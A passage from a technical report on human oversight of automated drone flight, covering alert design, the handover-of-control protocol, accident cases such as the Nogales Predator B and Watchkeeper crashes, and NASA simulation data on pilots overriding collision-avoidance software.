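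According to the same summary, people over-rely on advice less when they have to decide before seeing it. An operator with ten minutes to find a new landing site could mark a choice on the map before the station shows the automation's choice. In the 30-second conflict, this step would take time the operator needs to call the controller. It makes sense to reserve this step for slow decisions, although none of these experiments tested it on people supervising a flight.

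*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone would not have helped the pilots in the 2019 simulation, because nothing on the screen showed that the safe-looking altitudes were wrong. A display can help by drawing a conflict's predicted outcome separately from the recommendation, preferably using a different calculation, so that an error in one appears as a mismatch between the two.

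### Getting the operator's attention

This information is useful only if the operator looks at it. The US detect-and-avoid standard used in these studies had three alerts, each with its own symbol and spoken message. A preventive alert ("Traffic, monitor") marks an aircraft that will pass close above or below but stay well clear. A caution alert ("Traffic, avoid") means there is still time to call the controller, while a warning alert ("Traffic, maneuver now") means there is not.

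*Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, a NASA study by Monk, Fern and colleagues, clearly shows the value of combining spoken and visual warnings. They split 15 pilots into three groups. One had only the caution alert, another also heard the spoken warning, and the third heard the warning and saw the aircraft's symbol turn red. The table covers urgent conflicts, in which the first alert came 15 or 25 seconds before loss of well clear.

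| | Caution only | Spoken warning | Spoken warning and red symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to send a command | 12.6 s | 8.9 s | 8.1 s |
| Called the controller before manoeuvring | 76% | 42% | 12% |
| Lost well clear | 47% | 41% | 16% |

The sound accounted for most of the gain in speed. Adding the red symbol had little effect on speed, but far fewer pilots called the controller first. The difference in losses is less certain, because half of the losses in the sound-only group came from ineffective manoeuvres, mostly in one bad run by each of two pilots. However, pilots said that they could miss a spoken upgrade while talking to the controller, and that all three messages began with the same word.

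Williams found a much worse result than Monk and colleagues, although every warning turned the aircraft's symbol red and some were also audible. In 41 encounters that reached the warning level, pilots called the controller before manoeuvring 37 times, and they lost well clear in 25 of those. Yet 29 of the 32 pilots agreed afterwards that a warning means they should manoeuvre before calling. The silent warnings may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Williams's conflicts also all began at a lower alert level, so many pilots were probably already talking to the controller when the warning came. Williams suggests that they felt obliged to finish the conversation, and recommends training pilots to break it off.

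The display could also help. When the time for a clearance runs out, the request should change enough that the operator can't mistake it for a repeat. In the worked example, "Turn right 70°" could become "TURN NOW, CALL AFTERWARDS", in red and with a new sound.

Too many alert levels can also cause confusion. In Williams's study, the preventive and caution symbols were both yellow, and nine of the 23 pilots he asked took them for the same alert. Only 13 correctly identified the caution symbol. A later experiment, the FAA's *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems*, varied the status of the preventive alert. Pilots who received it only as an advisory, which ranks below a caution, were less likely to notice the aircraft early, but they responded just as quickly when a response was needed and lost well clear no more often. The result is preliminary, but it suggests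 that designers could make the lowest alert less prominent and reserve yellow for alerts that require a response.

Position on the screen matters most when the sound fails or the room is noisy. Williams placed the traffic display just above the pilot's primary field of view, the area within 15 degrees of the normal line of sight. In 16 encounters, pilots had neither sound nor an alert box inside that area, and in five of these the pilot never noticed the conflict. Every pilot noticed the conflict when the box was shown. The box did not shorten response times when the sound worked, so its value is as a backup.

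Williams's pilots were distracted but busy, and spent less than an hour in the simulator. An operator watching an automated delivery route may have had nothing to do since the last take-off. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) cites earlier research that links monitoring autonomous drones to boredom, and long missions with few breaks to mental fatigue and poorer situation awareness. It also notes that few experiments have studied operators on real flights beyond visual line of sight. Its own early field results showed little difference in awareness between levels of autonomy, but the pilots were a small and uniform group.

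A request should make sense to someone who has not looked at the aircraft for an hour, so it should begin with the aircraft's name and the problem. When the automation can predict a decision, such as one on the approach to a delivery site, it can also sound an early alert that the operator answers with a single key press. If the operator doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the station can alert a second operator while there is still time to brief them.

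## Carrying out the transfer and giving control back

An operator who agrees with the recommended turn can press SEND and let the autopilot fly it, but one who disagrees, or who faces a problem the autopilot can't handle, may need to take control. Control must then be transferred while the aircraft is flying, over a link that sometimes loses messages, and the control station and the aircraft must both register when the transfer has happened.

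### The exchange of messages

A transfer takes four messages:

1. Offer: the automation asks the operator to take control. The offer carries a number, a list of the functions to transfer and an expiry time.
2. Acceptance: the control station sends back the operator's agreement, with the number of the offer.
3. Confirmation: the aircraft checks that the acceptance is genuine and in time, switches to the operator's commands and reports the switch.
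4. Announcement: the aircraft tells every connected station who is in control, and keeps repeating it.

An operator who wants control without an offer sends a request, and the exchange continues from the confirmation.

Pressing a button on the ground does not transfer authority until the aircraft makes the switch. The switch belongs on board because that is the only place where commands from both parties meet. The aircraft can therefore enforce the basic rule that exactly one party commands each function at any moment. Different parties can command different functions, so an operator might choose the route while the autopilot keeps the wings level and a colleague points the camera.

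MAVLink, a message format for drones and control stations, has an older pair of messages that let a station request or release control and let the aircraft refuse a request because it is "already under control". Under a 2024 draft guide, *Multi GCS protocol* (GCS stands for ground control station), the aircraft also broadcasts about once a second which station is in control and whether another may take over without asking. It rejects commands from any other station and replies that permission is denied.

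A later version, described in *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026), relaxes the rule. One primary station has exclusive manual control, but secondary stations can still send other commands and whole missions. A secondary operator could therefore redirect an aircraft that the primary operator has left on autopilot. Davidsastresas (2025) explained that the protocol assumes operators are in contact and cooperating, and that it does not cover security. That may suit a test crew in one room, but a company with operators in several cities should treat sending a new mission as part of commanding the flight path.

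### When a message gets lost

Each message can fail to arrive, with different results:

| Lost message | Who has control | What the operator sees | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | The automation | Nothing | The aircraft repeats the offer until it expires, then carries out the default action |
| Acceptance | The automation | No confirmation | The station sends the acceptance again |
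| Confirmation | The operator, who may not know it | No confirmation | The next announcement shows the operator in control |
| One announcement | The operator | A status one second out of date | The next announcement corrects it |

The cases in the second and third rows look identical on the operator's screen. In one, the automation is still in charge, and in the other, the aircraft is waiting for commands from an operator who doesn't know they have control. Another acknowledgement would not remove the doubt, because the last message can always be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

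Repeated announcements of who has control shorten the doubt caused by a lost confirmation. If the link loses one message in five, the chance of losing the confirmation and the next three announcements is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that losses are independent, which they are not when a hill between the aircraft and the antenna blocks every message.

To keep the aircraft safe after the switch, the autopilot should therefore continue what it was doing until the operator's first command arrives. If neither a command nor a regular signal from the station arrives within a few seconds, the automation should take back control. ArduPilot's *RC Input (aka Pilot Input)* describes a similar time limit in a widely used autopilot. When steering messages sent over MAVLink stop, the software switches to the ordinary handheld radio controller within a few seconds. An aircraft beyond the operator's sight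 would have to fall back to its own automation, since nobody is nearby with a handheld controller.

Sending a message again is safe only if receiving it twice has the same effect as receiving it once. MAVLink tells stations to resend a changed setting if no confirmation arrives in time, which is harmless because setting a height limit to 400 feet twice still leaves it at 400. But an aircraft that receives "Turn right 70 degrees" twice could turn 140 degrees. The station should send the final heading instead, or number each command so that the aircraft carries it out only once. The number on an offer similarly prevents a delayed acceptance of one offer from triggering a transfer during the next.

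### Passing control between two people

In a transfer between two stations, the draft MAVLink guide has the aircraft refuse the second operator's request and forward it to the first operator, unless the first has allowed automatic takeover. The first operator can then release the aircraft, which leaves nobody in control until the second asks again. A reviewer of the draft noted that an aircraft with no controller accepts commands from any station.

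In the guide's other sequence, the first operator stays in control but allows takeover, and the second operator asks again. This is safer because it avoids the gap, but the permission applies to any station, so a third station that asked first would get the aircraft. Naming the intended recipient in the permission would prevent that.

The draft also did not specify what happens if the controlling station stops communicating. Without a time limit, a switched-off station could keep control indefinitely. The reviewer suggested allowing takeover after a short break in the connection and releasing the aircraft after a longer one.

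The outgoing and incoming pilots also need to talk. In Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand*, the human factors researcher Alan Hobbs notes that a remote pilot may hand over to someone on another continent and then go home, so the new pilot can't count on asking questions later. He suggests banning interruptions during crew transfers, as airlines do in the cockpit at low altitude. A careful briefing can also catch earlier mistakes. *The Cognitive Challenges of Flying a Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, 2016) covers 90 incidents collected from 23 drone pilots. In one, the handover to the incoming crew revealed that nobody had updated the lost-link route, which would have taken the aircraft into terrain.

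### Matching the controls

A handoff can cause an accident even when the messages are exchanged correctly, if the new station's controls are in the wrong position. If the throttle is at 40% on the old station and 80% on the new one, the transfer commands an unintended burst of power. A pilot in the study by Hobbs and colleagues described this happening before a flight. The first station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the second had the power at 80% and the brake off. When the second station took over, the aircraft jumped the chocks holding its wheels.

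The remedy is to match the two sets of controls before the switch, so that taking over does not itself command a change. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer, and it applies to on-screen settings as much as to levers. Suppose the automation has climbed from 6,000 to 6,400 feet to avoid traffic, but the operator's station still has 6,000 feet as its selected altitude. Taking control would send the aircraft back down towards the traffic. The station should load the aircraft's current heading, altitude and speed before it offers the operator control.

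### The crash near Nogales

The border-patrol Predator B described earlier, which crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006, could be flown from either of two nearly identical ground consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that the same lever on each console did different jobs depending on which console was in control. On the console in control, pushing the lever forward opened the fuel valve, moving it to the middle closed the valve, and pulling it back turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris. The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle, which locked the iris.

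During the flight, the pilot's console froze, and he decided to switch control to the other one. The checklist required a pilot at each console and required him to match the second console's levers to his own before switching, which meant moving its fuel lever forward. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), he said he was in a "hurry" and did neither. The second console's fuel lever was still in the position that had locked the camera's iris, so it cut off the fuel when control switched.

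He could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why. The main display on the camera console was not showing engine data, because camera operators don't normally use it. An alarm sounded, but every fault set off the same tone, and a technician in the room thought it meant a lost satellite link. The pilot told the technician that the second console had frozen too. They shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, which called for a climb to 15,000 feet. Without engine power, the aircraft kept descending until hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal.

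The second console had been working all along. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. In July 2004, the crew of a similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard had restarted its engine after changing control positions cut off the fuel in the same way.

The pilot had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours. Most of his drone experience was on the Predator A, which had no such lever, and his training records showed no specific training in switching consoles. The autopilot had been holding altitude, speed and heading, so he probably had time to use the checklist. The NTSB included his failure to use it in the probable cause, but its first recommendation was to change the equipment so that a pilot could not shut down the engine by accident.

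After the crash, the designers proposed an interlock that would block a transfer while the levers were in different positions. The NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it. A working interlock would have prevented this crash, but it needs a reliable position to compare with the new console's lever. A frozen console may report old positions, so comparing the lever with the fuel valve on the aircraft seems safer. The interlock must also show the pilot which lever to move, or it could block an urgent takeover without explanation.

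### Taking over deliberately and by accident

A takeover control should be quick to use deliberately and hard to trigger by accident. Moving the stick, as in the helicopter simulation by Smith and colleagues, is the fastest method because the same movement takes control and starts the manoeuvre. Knocking the stick can also take control, so the software should ignore very small or brief movements. Many ground stations have only a mouse and keyboard, and the nearest equivalent there is to treat any new flight command as a takeover.

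A dedicated button separates taking control from choosing a manoeuvre, which takes longer but makes the operator's intention clearer. The button needs a location and shape that distinguish it from other controls. One pilot in the incident study meant to lower the landing gear but, from habit, pressed the red button that switched off the stability system. The aircraft banked 20 degrees before he recovered it.

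Requiring several steps gives more protection only if one accident cannot complete them all. In one incident, an operator put a manual down on a keyboard, and pressure on the space bar selected and armed the command to end the flight. The operator noticed the resulting countdown and cancelled it. Two different actions, such as selecting an aircraft on the screen and then pressing a separate physical button, would have been harder to do by accident.

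Some accidental takeovers happen without anyone using a takeover control. In one case, a pilot preparing to receive an aircraft from another station had left his transmitters on, and he gained control of the aircraft when he turned his antenna to pick up the picture it was sending. If the aircraft had required a valid acceptance before switching stations, it would have ignored his stronger signal.

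### NASA's trial of automatic avoidance

Rorie, Sadler and colleagues (2019) tested a two-step takeover in *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results*. Five active-duty drone pilots supervised software that flew resolution advisories automatically and, in some trials, then returned the aircraft to its course. While the software was flying a climb, for example, the pilot could command a turn, but had to click "Disengage" before entering a new climb or descent. The researchers added this lock to prevent pilots from contradicting an advisory by mistake.

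Four of the five found the process too cumbersome, and one said, "I don't like being locked out." They wanted any new command to override the automation. As a compromise, Rorie and colleagues suggest that the station accept the command but prompt the pilot to confirm it if it contradicts the advisory. This would add a step only where a mistake could cause a collision.

All five pilots thought the signs that the automation had taken control needed to be easier to see. They suggested flashing the status box, moving it or changing the colour of the aircraft's symbol. Four thought a spoken message was necessary when the automation began a manoeuvre ("Executing") or a return to course ("Returning"). All five wanted a sound to mark the end of the conflict, and three wanted one when they disengaged the automation.

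Once in each automated trial, the display showed the automation as engaged when it was doing nothing. No alarm sounded, and pilots took about 6.5 seconds to notice. They sent their own manoeuvre an average of 14.9 seconds after the advisory, using nearly half of the 30 seconds that an advisory normally gives. When they flew manually from the start, they took an average of 6.1 seconds. An indicator based on the aircraft's measured turn or climb, rather than on the mode selected in the software, could have revealed the problem sooner.

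The study had only five pilots, the advisories were prepared in advance, and the pilots had no background traffic or other tasks. A busy operator would probably take longer to notice such a failure. All five pilots found the automation useful despite the failures.

### Giving control back

When the danger has passed, a person or the system must decide that normal flight can resume. At a 2018 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), Marcie Langelier of the US Navy described returning control to the automation as a separate issue. Like the first transfer, the return needs a trigger, a check and a confirmation. Before it begins, the hazard should be gone, the route should be valid from the aircraft's present position, and the operator should know what will happen next.

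The first condition is harder to test than it looks because a "clear of conflict" message means that the aircraft are safe on their present courses, and the return changes one of those courses. Suppose a drone flying at 120 knots turns off its route to avoid a light aircraft ahead flying the same way at 100 knots. The turn ends the conflict, but if the drone then rejoins its route one nautical mile behind the slower aircraft, it will catch up in three minutes.

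The way an aircraft turns back can also recreate the conflict. In the helicopter simulation, the autopilot sometimes kept the aircraft turning in the direction of the avoidance manoeuvre until it had completed a full circle. After the average automatic turn of 83 degrees, completing the circle at 3 degrees a second would take another 92 seconds. At 120 knots, the circle would be about 7,700 feet across, nearly twice the horizontal well-clear distance. In some encounters, turning full circle put the aircraft back on a collision course with the one it had just avoided. Pilots stopped the automatic return in 12% of encounters, most often for this reason.

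Before a return, the software checked only the conflict alert and the warning bands, not the path the autopilot was about to fly. A better system would predict the whole return path and check it against the other aircraft's expected movement. If the path failed the check, the software could try a turn the other way or a later point on the route, and hold a safe heading until one of these options passed.

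Operators flying by hand need the same check. Smith and colleagues recorded four severe losses of well clear in 360 encounters, all because pilots tried to return to course too early. The display could draw the return path and mark any part that would bring the aircraft too close to the other aircraft again.

The second condition covers everything else that may have changed. The next waypoint may now be behind the aircraft, or the direct path to it may cross high ground. The detour may have used battery charge needed for the original route. An operator who climbed to 7,000 feet to clear a ridge should not hand control to an autopilot still set to 6,000 feet. Control matching therefore applies in this direction too, and the automation should hold the current height until it has a valid new plan.

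The return to course normally needs the air traffic controller's approval, even though the avoidance manoeuvre does not. In NASA's 2019 trial, the automatic return began as soon as the conflict cleared, while pilots took four to eight seconds to notice and contact the controller. At 3 degrees a second, an aircraft could turn 12 to 24 degrees in that time. The pilots wanted the return to be more predictable, and Rorie and colleagues suggest delaying it until the pilot approves.

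Approval also helps with the third condition, because the operator has to look at the plan before it starts. "Automation surprise" is the confusion that follows when an operator cannot tell what the system is doing, why, or what it will do next. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones about times when they or the system had intervened in automated flight. The pilots mentioned display indications more than any other factor. To prevent automation surprise, the control station could show "Autopilot in control: left turn to waypoint 6, staying at 7,000 ft", and the operator could watch until the turn begins.

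While the aircraft waits for a busy operator to approve its return, it keeps flying away from its route and using energy. The proposal to return therefore needs its own deadline and default action. If the path is clear and the controller has already approved it, the aircraft could return by default. Otherwise, it could hold in a safe area while the operator works out the route.

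## When the operator rejects, overrides or ignores the automation

A takeover request can end in four ways: the operator accepts the recommendation, rejects it and chooses an alternative, rejects it without choosing one, or does not answer. ACCEPT and REJECT buttons alone cannot distinguish between the two kinds of rejection. The difference matters because the aircraft still needs a flight path when the operator rejects the recommendation without choosing an alternative.

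### The four answers

A protocol could handle the answers like this:

| Answer | What the automation does next | When it may ask again | Whether it may act against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Checks that the manoeuvre is still safe, then flies it | When the manoeuvre must go beyond what the operator accepted | Only to stop a manoeuvre that has become unsafe |
| Rejection with an alternative | Checks the alternative, then flies it | When the alternative stops working or a new hazard appears | Not on information the operator has already seen |
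| Rejection without an alternative | Continues its present action and offers another option | Once straight away, then only when something changes | Not until an emergency threshold |
| Silence | Repeats the request, alerts a second person, and takes the default action at the deadline | Until the deadline | There is no answer to act against |

A manoeuvre can grow after the operator accepts it. In NASA's 2023 simulator study, Smith and colleagues found that the first heading in a turn advisory averaged about 64 degrees from the aircraft's course, and the last about 111. Only four of 211 turn advisories kept their original heading. An operator who accepts a 70-degree turn may know that a 111-degree turn would take the aircraft into a storm. The request should therefore state a limit, such as "right turn, up to 120°", and the automation should request approval again before exceeding it.

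When the operator sends an alternative and the software predicts a hazard, the station can identify the hazard and prompt the operator once to confirm. If there is no time for that, a reasonable rule is for the aircraft to follow the operator's choice unless the software predicts a collision. A predicted loss of well clear would not justify overriding the operator, who may be accepting a smaller gap to avoid something worse.

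A REJECT button does not show whether the operator wants to stay on course or see another recommendation. Replacing it with two buttons, HOLD COURSE and SHOW ANOTHER, would remove this ambiguity. If the automation repeats a rejected recommendation when nothing has changed, the operator only learns to ignore it.

A rejection also applies only to the situation the operator saw. An operator who rejects an early right turn 80 seconds before closest approach has not rejected the resolution advisory that may follow 50 seconds later. The aircraft can fly that advisory, provided the operator has been warned that it will do so and is still able to stop it.

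A lack of response does not show whether the operator consents or refuses, because the link may have failed or the operator may be away from the station. A response that arrives garbled or after the deadline counts as no response. If the default action has already begun, the station should treat a late response as a new command and show the operator what it would now change.

### Acting on approval or acting unless vetoed

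The designer decides in advance what happens if the operator doesn't respond. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then acts. At level 7, it acts first and informs the human afterwards. The model applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so an aircraft can detect traffic on its own but wait for a person to choose the turn.

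The approval and veto rules differ only when the operator doesn't answer in time. Suppose the recommended manoeuvre is right in 95% of cases. If 100 operators stay silent, an aircraft that needs approval does nothing 100 times. An aircraft that acts unless vetoed flies 95 right manoeuvres and five wrong ones. If a right manoeuvre does no harm, the veto rule is better whenever

eW < N

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, W is the harm from a wrong manoeuvre and N is the harm from doing nothing. With e at 5%, a wrong manoeuvre has to be more than 20 times as bad as none before approval becomes the better rule.

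In a traffic conflict, doing nothing may cause a collision, and a wrong turn can hardly be 20 times worse than that. A drone hovering over a blocked landing site should wait for approval, because waiting only uses some battery charge, while landing on a person would be far more than 20 times worse. As the battery runs down, however, waiting becomes more harmful, and at some point the drone should switch to a safer landing site unless the operator objects.

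A veto also needs enough time for someone to use it. When the automation failed without an alarm in NASA's 2019 trial of automatic avoidance, pilots took an average of 14.9 seconds to send a manoeuvre of their own. With a five-second veto window, most wrong manoeuvres would start before a remote operator could object. This suggests a rough division:

| Time budget | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
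| Minutes, and waiting is safe | Act only on approval | Choosing a new landing site |
| More than about 20 seconds, and waiting is unsafe | Act unless vetoed | Turning back from icing ahead |
| Less than about 20 seconds | Act at once, inform the operator and allow interruption | Flying a resolution advisory |

An early turn away from traffic only partly fits the middle row. It usually needs a controller's clearance, which the software cannot request. This is one reason to leave the decision to the operator until the advisory is issued.

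Some airliners already act when a crew doesn't respond. IFATCA's *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes an emergency descent system on the Airbus A350. If the cabin loses pressure, the system alerts the crew and starts a descent if they do not react. A crew short of oxygen may be unable to respond, so the lack of a response is a sign that the aircraft should descend. A similar system on some Dassault business jets triggers when the autopilot is on, the aircraft is above 30,000 feet and the cabin pressure has fallen to the level found at 9,700 feet or higher. It turns the aircraft 90 degrees left, descends to 15,000 feet and stays active until someone disengages the autopilot.

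Parasuraman and colleagues would judge any such arrangement first by its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. A veto rule does poorly on complacency because an operator who has let the countdown run out 200 times without harm will probably do so again, even when the recommendation is wrong.

### What pilots refused in NASA's 2023 study

The 2023 study is the most direct evidence on what people do when they can overrule avoidance software. Smith and colleagues recruited 12 helicopter pilots, who averaged 1,500 civilian helicopter hours, to sit in a simulated electric air taxi. Each pilot flew ten encounters under each of three conditions. In one, the pilot responded by hand to the caution alert and to any resolution advisory that followed. In the other two, pilots were told to ignore the caution alerts so that the encounters would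 progress to an advisory. The pilot flew the advisory by hand in one of these conditions, and in the other the automation flew it and the pilot could interrupt.

| | Advisories by hand | Advisories automatic | Caution alerts by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to respond | 2.05 s | Under 1 s (software) | 3.87 s |
| Encounters with a loss of well clear | 65 of 120 | 68 of 120 | 9 of 120 |
| Severe losses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
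| Advisories that pilots contradicted | 8 | 9 | 3 |

A severe loss means the aircraft came within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically at the same time. No encounter led to a near mid-air collision.

The response times do not apply to a ground station. The pilots had a control stick in hand, had no controller to call and faced one conflict after another. Smith and colleagues consider the advisory times about the fastest anyone could expect. Remote pilots in the 2019 simulation took about 17 seconds to respond to a caution alert.

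Pilots stopped eight of the 120 automatic avoidance manoeuvres (7%) and 14 of the 120 automatic returns to course (12%). Across all conditions, they contradicted 20 advisories, fewer than 8% of those issued, for these reasons:

| Why the pilot contradicted the advisory | Cases |
|---|---|
| A descent seemed to bring the aircraft too close to the ground | 10 |
| The advisory kept commanding more turn after the pilot thought the turn was sufficient | 3 |
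| The pilot preferred a climb or descent to the commanded turn | 3 |
| The pilot returned to course before the advisory cleared | 2 |
| The pilot ignored a climb or descent added to an existing turn | 2 |

That version of the software had no terrain data, but the pilots could see the hills on the simulator's screens, so in half of the overrides they were using information the software lacked. Those overrides show that the pilots thought the descents were dangerous, although the study did not test whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. Some of the objections to turns also had a sound basis, because if the other aircraft is crossing from left to right, a right turn can leave the two flying side by side, while a climb would end the conflict sooner.

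The pilots contradicted nine advisories when the software was flying and eight when they were flying themselves, so automation did not make them noticeably more reluctant to intervene. Seven of the 12 pilots preferred the automatic version. But supervision is easiest under the conditions tested, in which the software always executed the advisories perfectly and the pilots had nothing else to do.

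### More overrides, then none

In a later NASA simulation, the software had some knowledge of the ground, and pilots overrode it more often. *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, by Rorie, Smith and colleagues, reports on six helicopter pilots who each flew 60 encounters in a full-motion simulator. The study tested two versions of the software. The version for pilots on board gave advisories without any earlier guidance on where to fly, and it never commanded a descent below 750 feet above the ground. The version designed mainly for remote pilots gave guidance before the advisories and treated the ground as another aircraft to avoid, which let descents continue lower.

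NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA)* (2023), a briefing on the same simulation, counts the encounters in which pilots did not fully comply:

| | Version for onboard pilots | Version for remote pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 11 of 60 (18%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Hover | 8 of 60 (13%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Approach to landing | No advisories issued | 11 of 60 (18%) |

Pilots departed from the advisories in 47 of 234 encounters, or 20%. Terrain was the reason in 18 of these, including all 15 hover cases with the remote-pilot version. Adding terrain data had not solved the problem, because the software accepted a smaller gap above the ground than the pilots did. In another 17 cases, pilots climbed or descended when advised to level off.

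Four approaches ended in near mid-air collisions. NASA reports that in two of them the pilots had obeyed an advisory to level off. In the other two, the software was giving no advisories, and the pilots chose their own manoeuvres after they saw the other aircraft. Four events are too few to show whether software or eyesight is safer, but they show that complying with an advisory can lead to a near collision, so the pilots who refused to level off had some reason to do so. According to NASA's briefing, the next version of the software would not issue that advisory against traffic near an airport and would keep a larger buffer above terrain.

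That next version flew in October 2023, in Rorie and Smith's helicopter tests, and the pilots overrode none of its 22 advisories. This apparently large improvement could be due to chance, because the sample is small. If pilots override 7.6% of advisories, as in the first simulation, they would still override none in 22 about 18% of the time. At the later simulation's 20%, the chance would be under 1%, so something had probably changed. One difference is that the flights stayed above 1,500 feet over water, which removed the most common reason for an override. Another is that only two pilots flew the test aircraft, each beside a safety pilot.

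The pilots complied with three manoeuvres that they called unacceptable, so the absence of an override did not mean that they agreed with the software. Two were the interrupted climbs described earlier, and the third was a 122-degree turn that took them in the same direction as the other aircraft. In a separate encounter, the software commanded a descent and then levelled the aircraft off while the other aircraft was still descending towards it, and the test conductor called off the run. Once, the automation kept turning the aircraft after the turn advisory had ended, and the pilot noticed. An operating company that counted only overrides would have missed all of these events.

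### The four severe losses

The 2023 simulator study also contains the best evidence against trusting the pilot. Its pilots caught hazards that the software could not detect, but all four severe losses of well clear happened because pilots turned back towards their course too soon, recreating conflicts that the software had just resolved.

These facts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. The pilot knew about the hill, which is what refusing a descent towards it requires. Deciding when to turn back requires estimating where two moving aircraft will be in a minute, and software usually does that better. Three of the four losses also happened while the pilot was flying everything by hand, so they provide little evidence about overriding automation, and a ban on overrides would not have prevented them. The check of the return path proposed earlier might have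 prevented all four.

The same check should also catch an automatic return that circles back into a conflict. So the study supports checking every return, whether the pilot or the automation starts it, more than it supports taking the avoidance manoeuvre away from the pilot.

### Three Watchkeeper crashes

The British Army's Watchkeeper is a half-tonne surveillance drone that lands itself. It has crashed after crews overrode automation that was preventing it from landing, and also after a crew interrupted an automatic attempt to fly away.

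The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes how the crew can override the aircraft's automatic landing checks. During an approach, the onboard computer checks for 21 conditions, such as drifting off the glide path or losing an altimeter, and makes the aircraft climb away if it finds one. The crew can switch off 12 of these checks individually. A "master override" switches off those 12 and eight others, leaving only the crew's own abort command. The manufacturer recommended it for cases where another attempt at landing would put lives at greater risk. Two of the individual overrides were swapped, a known fault, so selecting one activated the other.

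In November 2015, the drone WK006 abandoned two landings in low cloud at Boscombe Down in southern England. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight and then engaged the master override. On the third approach, reflections from the cloud made the laser altimeters read less than a metre. The software registered a touchdown and then a bounce, which would normally have led it to abandon the landing. With the override on, it continued the landing, registered the aircraft as on the ground while it was still flying, and pushed the nose down to put weight on the front wheel. The drone hit the runway at 35 degrees nose-down.

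The Register reports that another Watchkeeper had crashed in much the same way in 2014, after its crew used the override to land ahead of a storm. BBC News' *Aberporth airfield crash drone scrapped, says MoD report* notes that this crew included two experienced former RAF pilots.

The inquiry into WK006 named the flawed landing logic as a cause, so these crashes can't be read only as people overruling a machine that was right. The master override did not give the crew control of the aircraft, because Watchkeeper's crew can only send commands to the flight computer. It left the same faulty software flying with most of its checks removed. A better override would have let the crew dismiss the low cloud, which they understood, and kept the check on a false touchdown.

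The drone WK050 crashed in Wales in June 2018. BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* quotes the main findings of a redacted report that the Ministry of Defence (2019) released after a freedom of information request. The drone touched down too far along the runway and veered to the right. Its computer did not register the touchdown, so near the end of the runway the computer abandoned the landing, applied power and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 40 feet, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the touchdown point.

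The report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". It found that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed the climb and could have tried again. The computer had made the first mistake, but by the time the pilot acted, its response to that mistake was the safe one. The pilot also couldn't undo the engine cut, because a drone at 40 feet is too low to recover from a stopped engine.

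An on-screen message such as "Going around, climbing to 500 ft" might have helped by showing the pilot that the climb was deliberate. In the design that the Defence Safety Authority describes, the crew learn why the computer abandoned a landing only after the aircraft has started to climb away. If that was still so in 2018, the pilot had to make sense of an unexpected climb within seconds. An engine-cut control could also require confirmation when the aircraft is airborne and climbing, and the pilot could still use it.

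### The case for final human authority

The strongest argument for letting the operator overrule the automation at any moment is that designers cannot foresee everything their software fails to account for. The first NASA simulation lacked terrain data. The second had some, but its margins were too small for the pilots. Watchkeeper's designers did not allow for altimeters registering cloud as ground. Engineers could fix each of these faults once they knew about it, but if nobody can interrupt the automation, it must also cope with faults that nobody has found yet.

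Accountability is also a reason to let the operator override the automation. US rules for small drones make the remote pilot the final authority, and it is hard to hold pilots accountable for a manoeuvre they saw was wrong but could not stop. If the pilot cannot override the system, accountability would have to shift openly to the company that chose it and the manufacturer that built it.

Airliner rules let the pilot take over even in the most tightly automated part of a flight. EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2*, the European regulator's requirements for all-weather operations, forbids any change to the flight path on final approach while the autopilot is engaged, except by starting an automatic climb away. But the pilot must be able to disconnect the automatic landing system at any time without out-of-balance controls making the aircraft lurch. Watchkeeper's master override, by contrast, kept the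 automation flying but removed its protections.

### The case for a lock in the last seconds

The opposing argument is that a late override has little chance of improving the outcome and a good chance of making it worse. In NASA's 2019 trial, remote pilots flying an advisory by hand took an average of 6.1 seconds to send a manoeuvre. At 1,000 feet a minute, the aircraft then takes another six seconds to climb 100 feet, the vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision. An operator who begins to respond less than about 12 seconds before closest approach cannot, on average, gain even that much height. Reversing a climb that the automation has already begun takes longer still and loses the separation gained so far.

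People also make errors under this kind of pressure. In the full-motion simulation, one pilot began to descend when the advisory was to climb. In the flight test, a pilot responding to a caution alert at low speed briefly climbed towards the other aircraft. Both pilots were at the controls in a cockpit, while a remote operator would be working from a display that lags events by several seconds.

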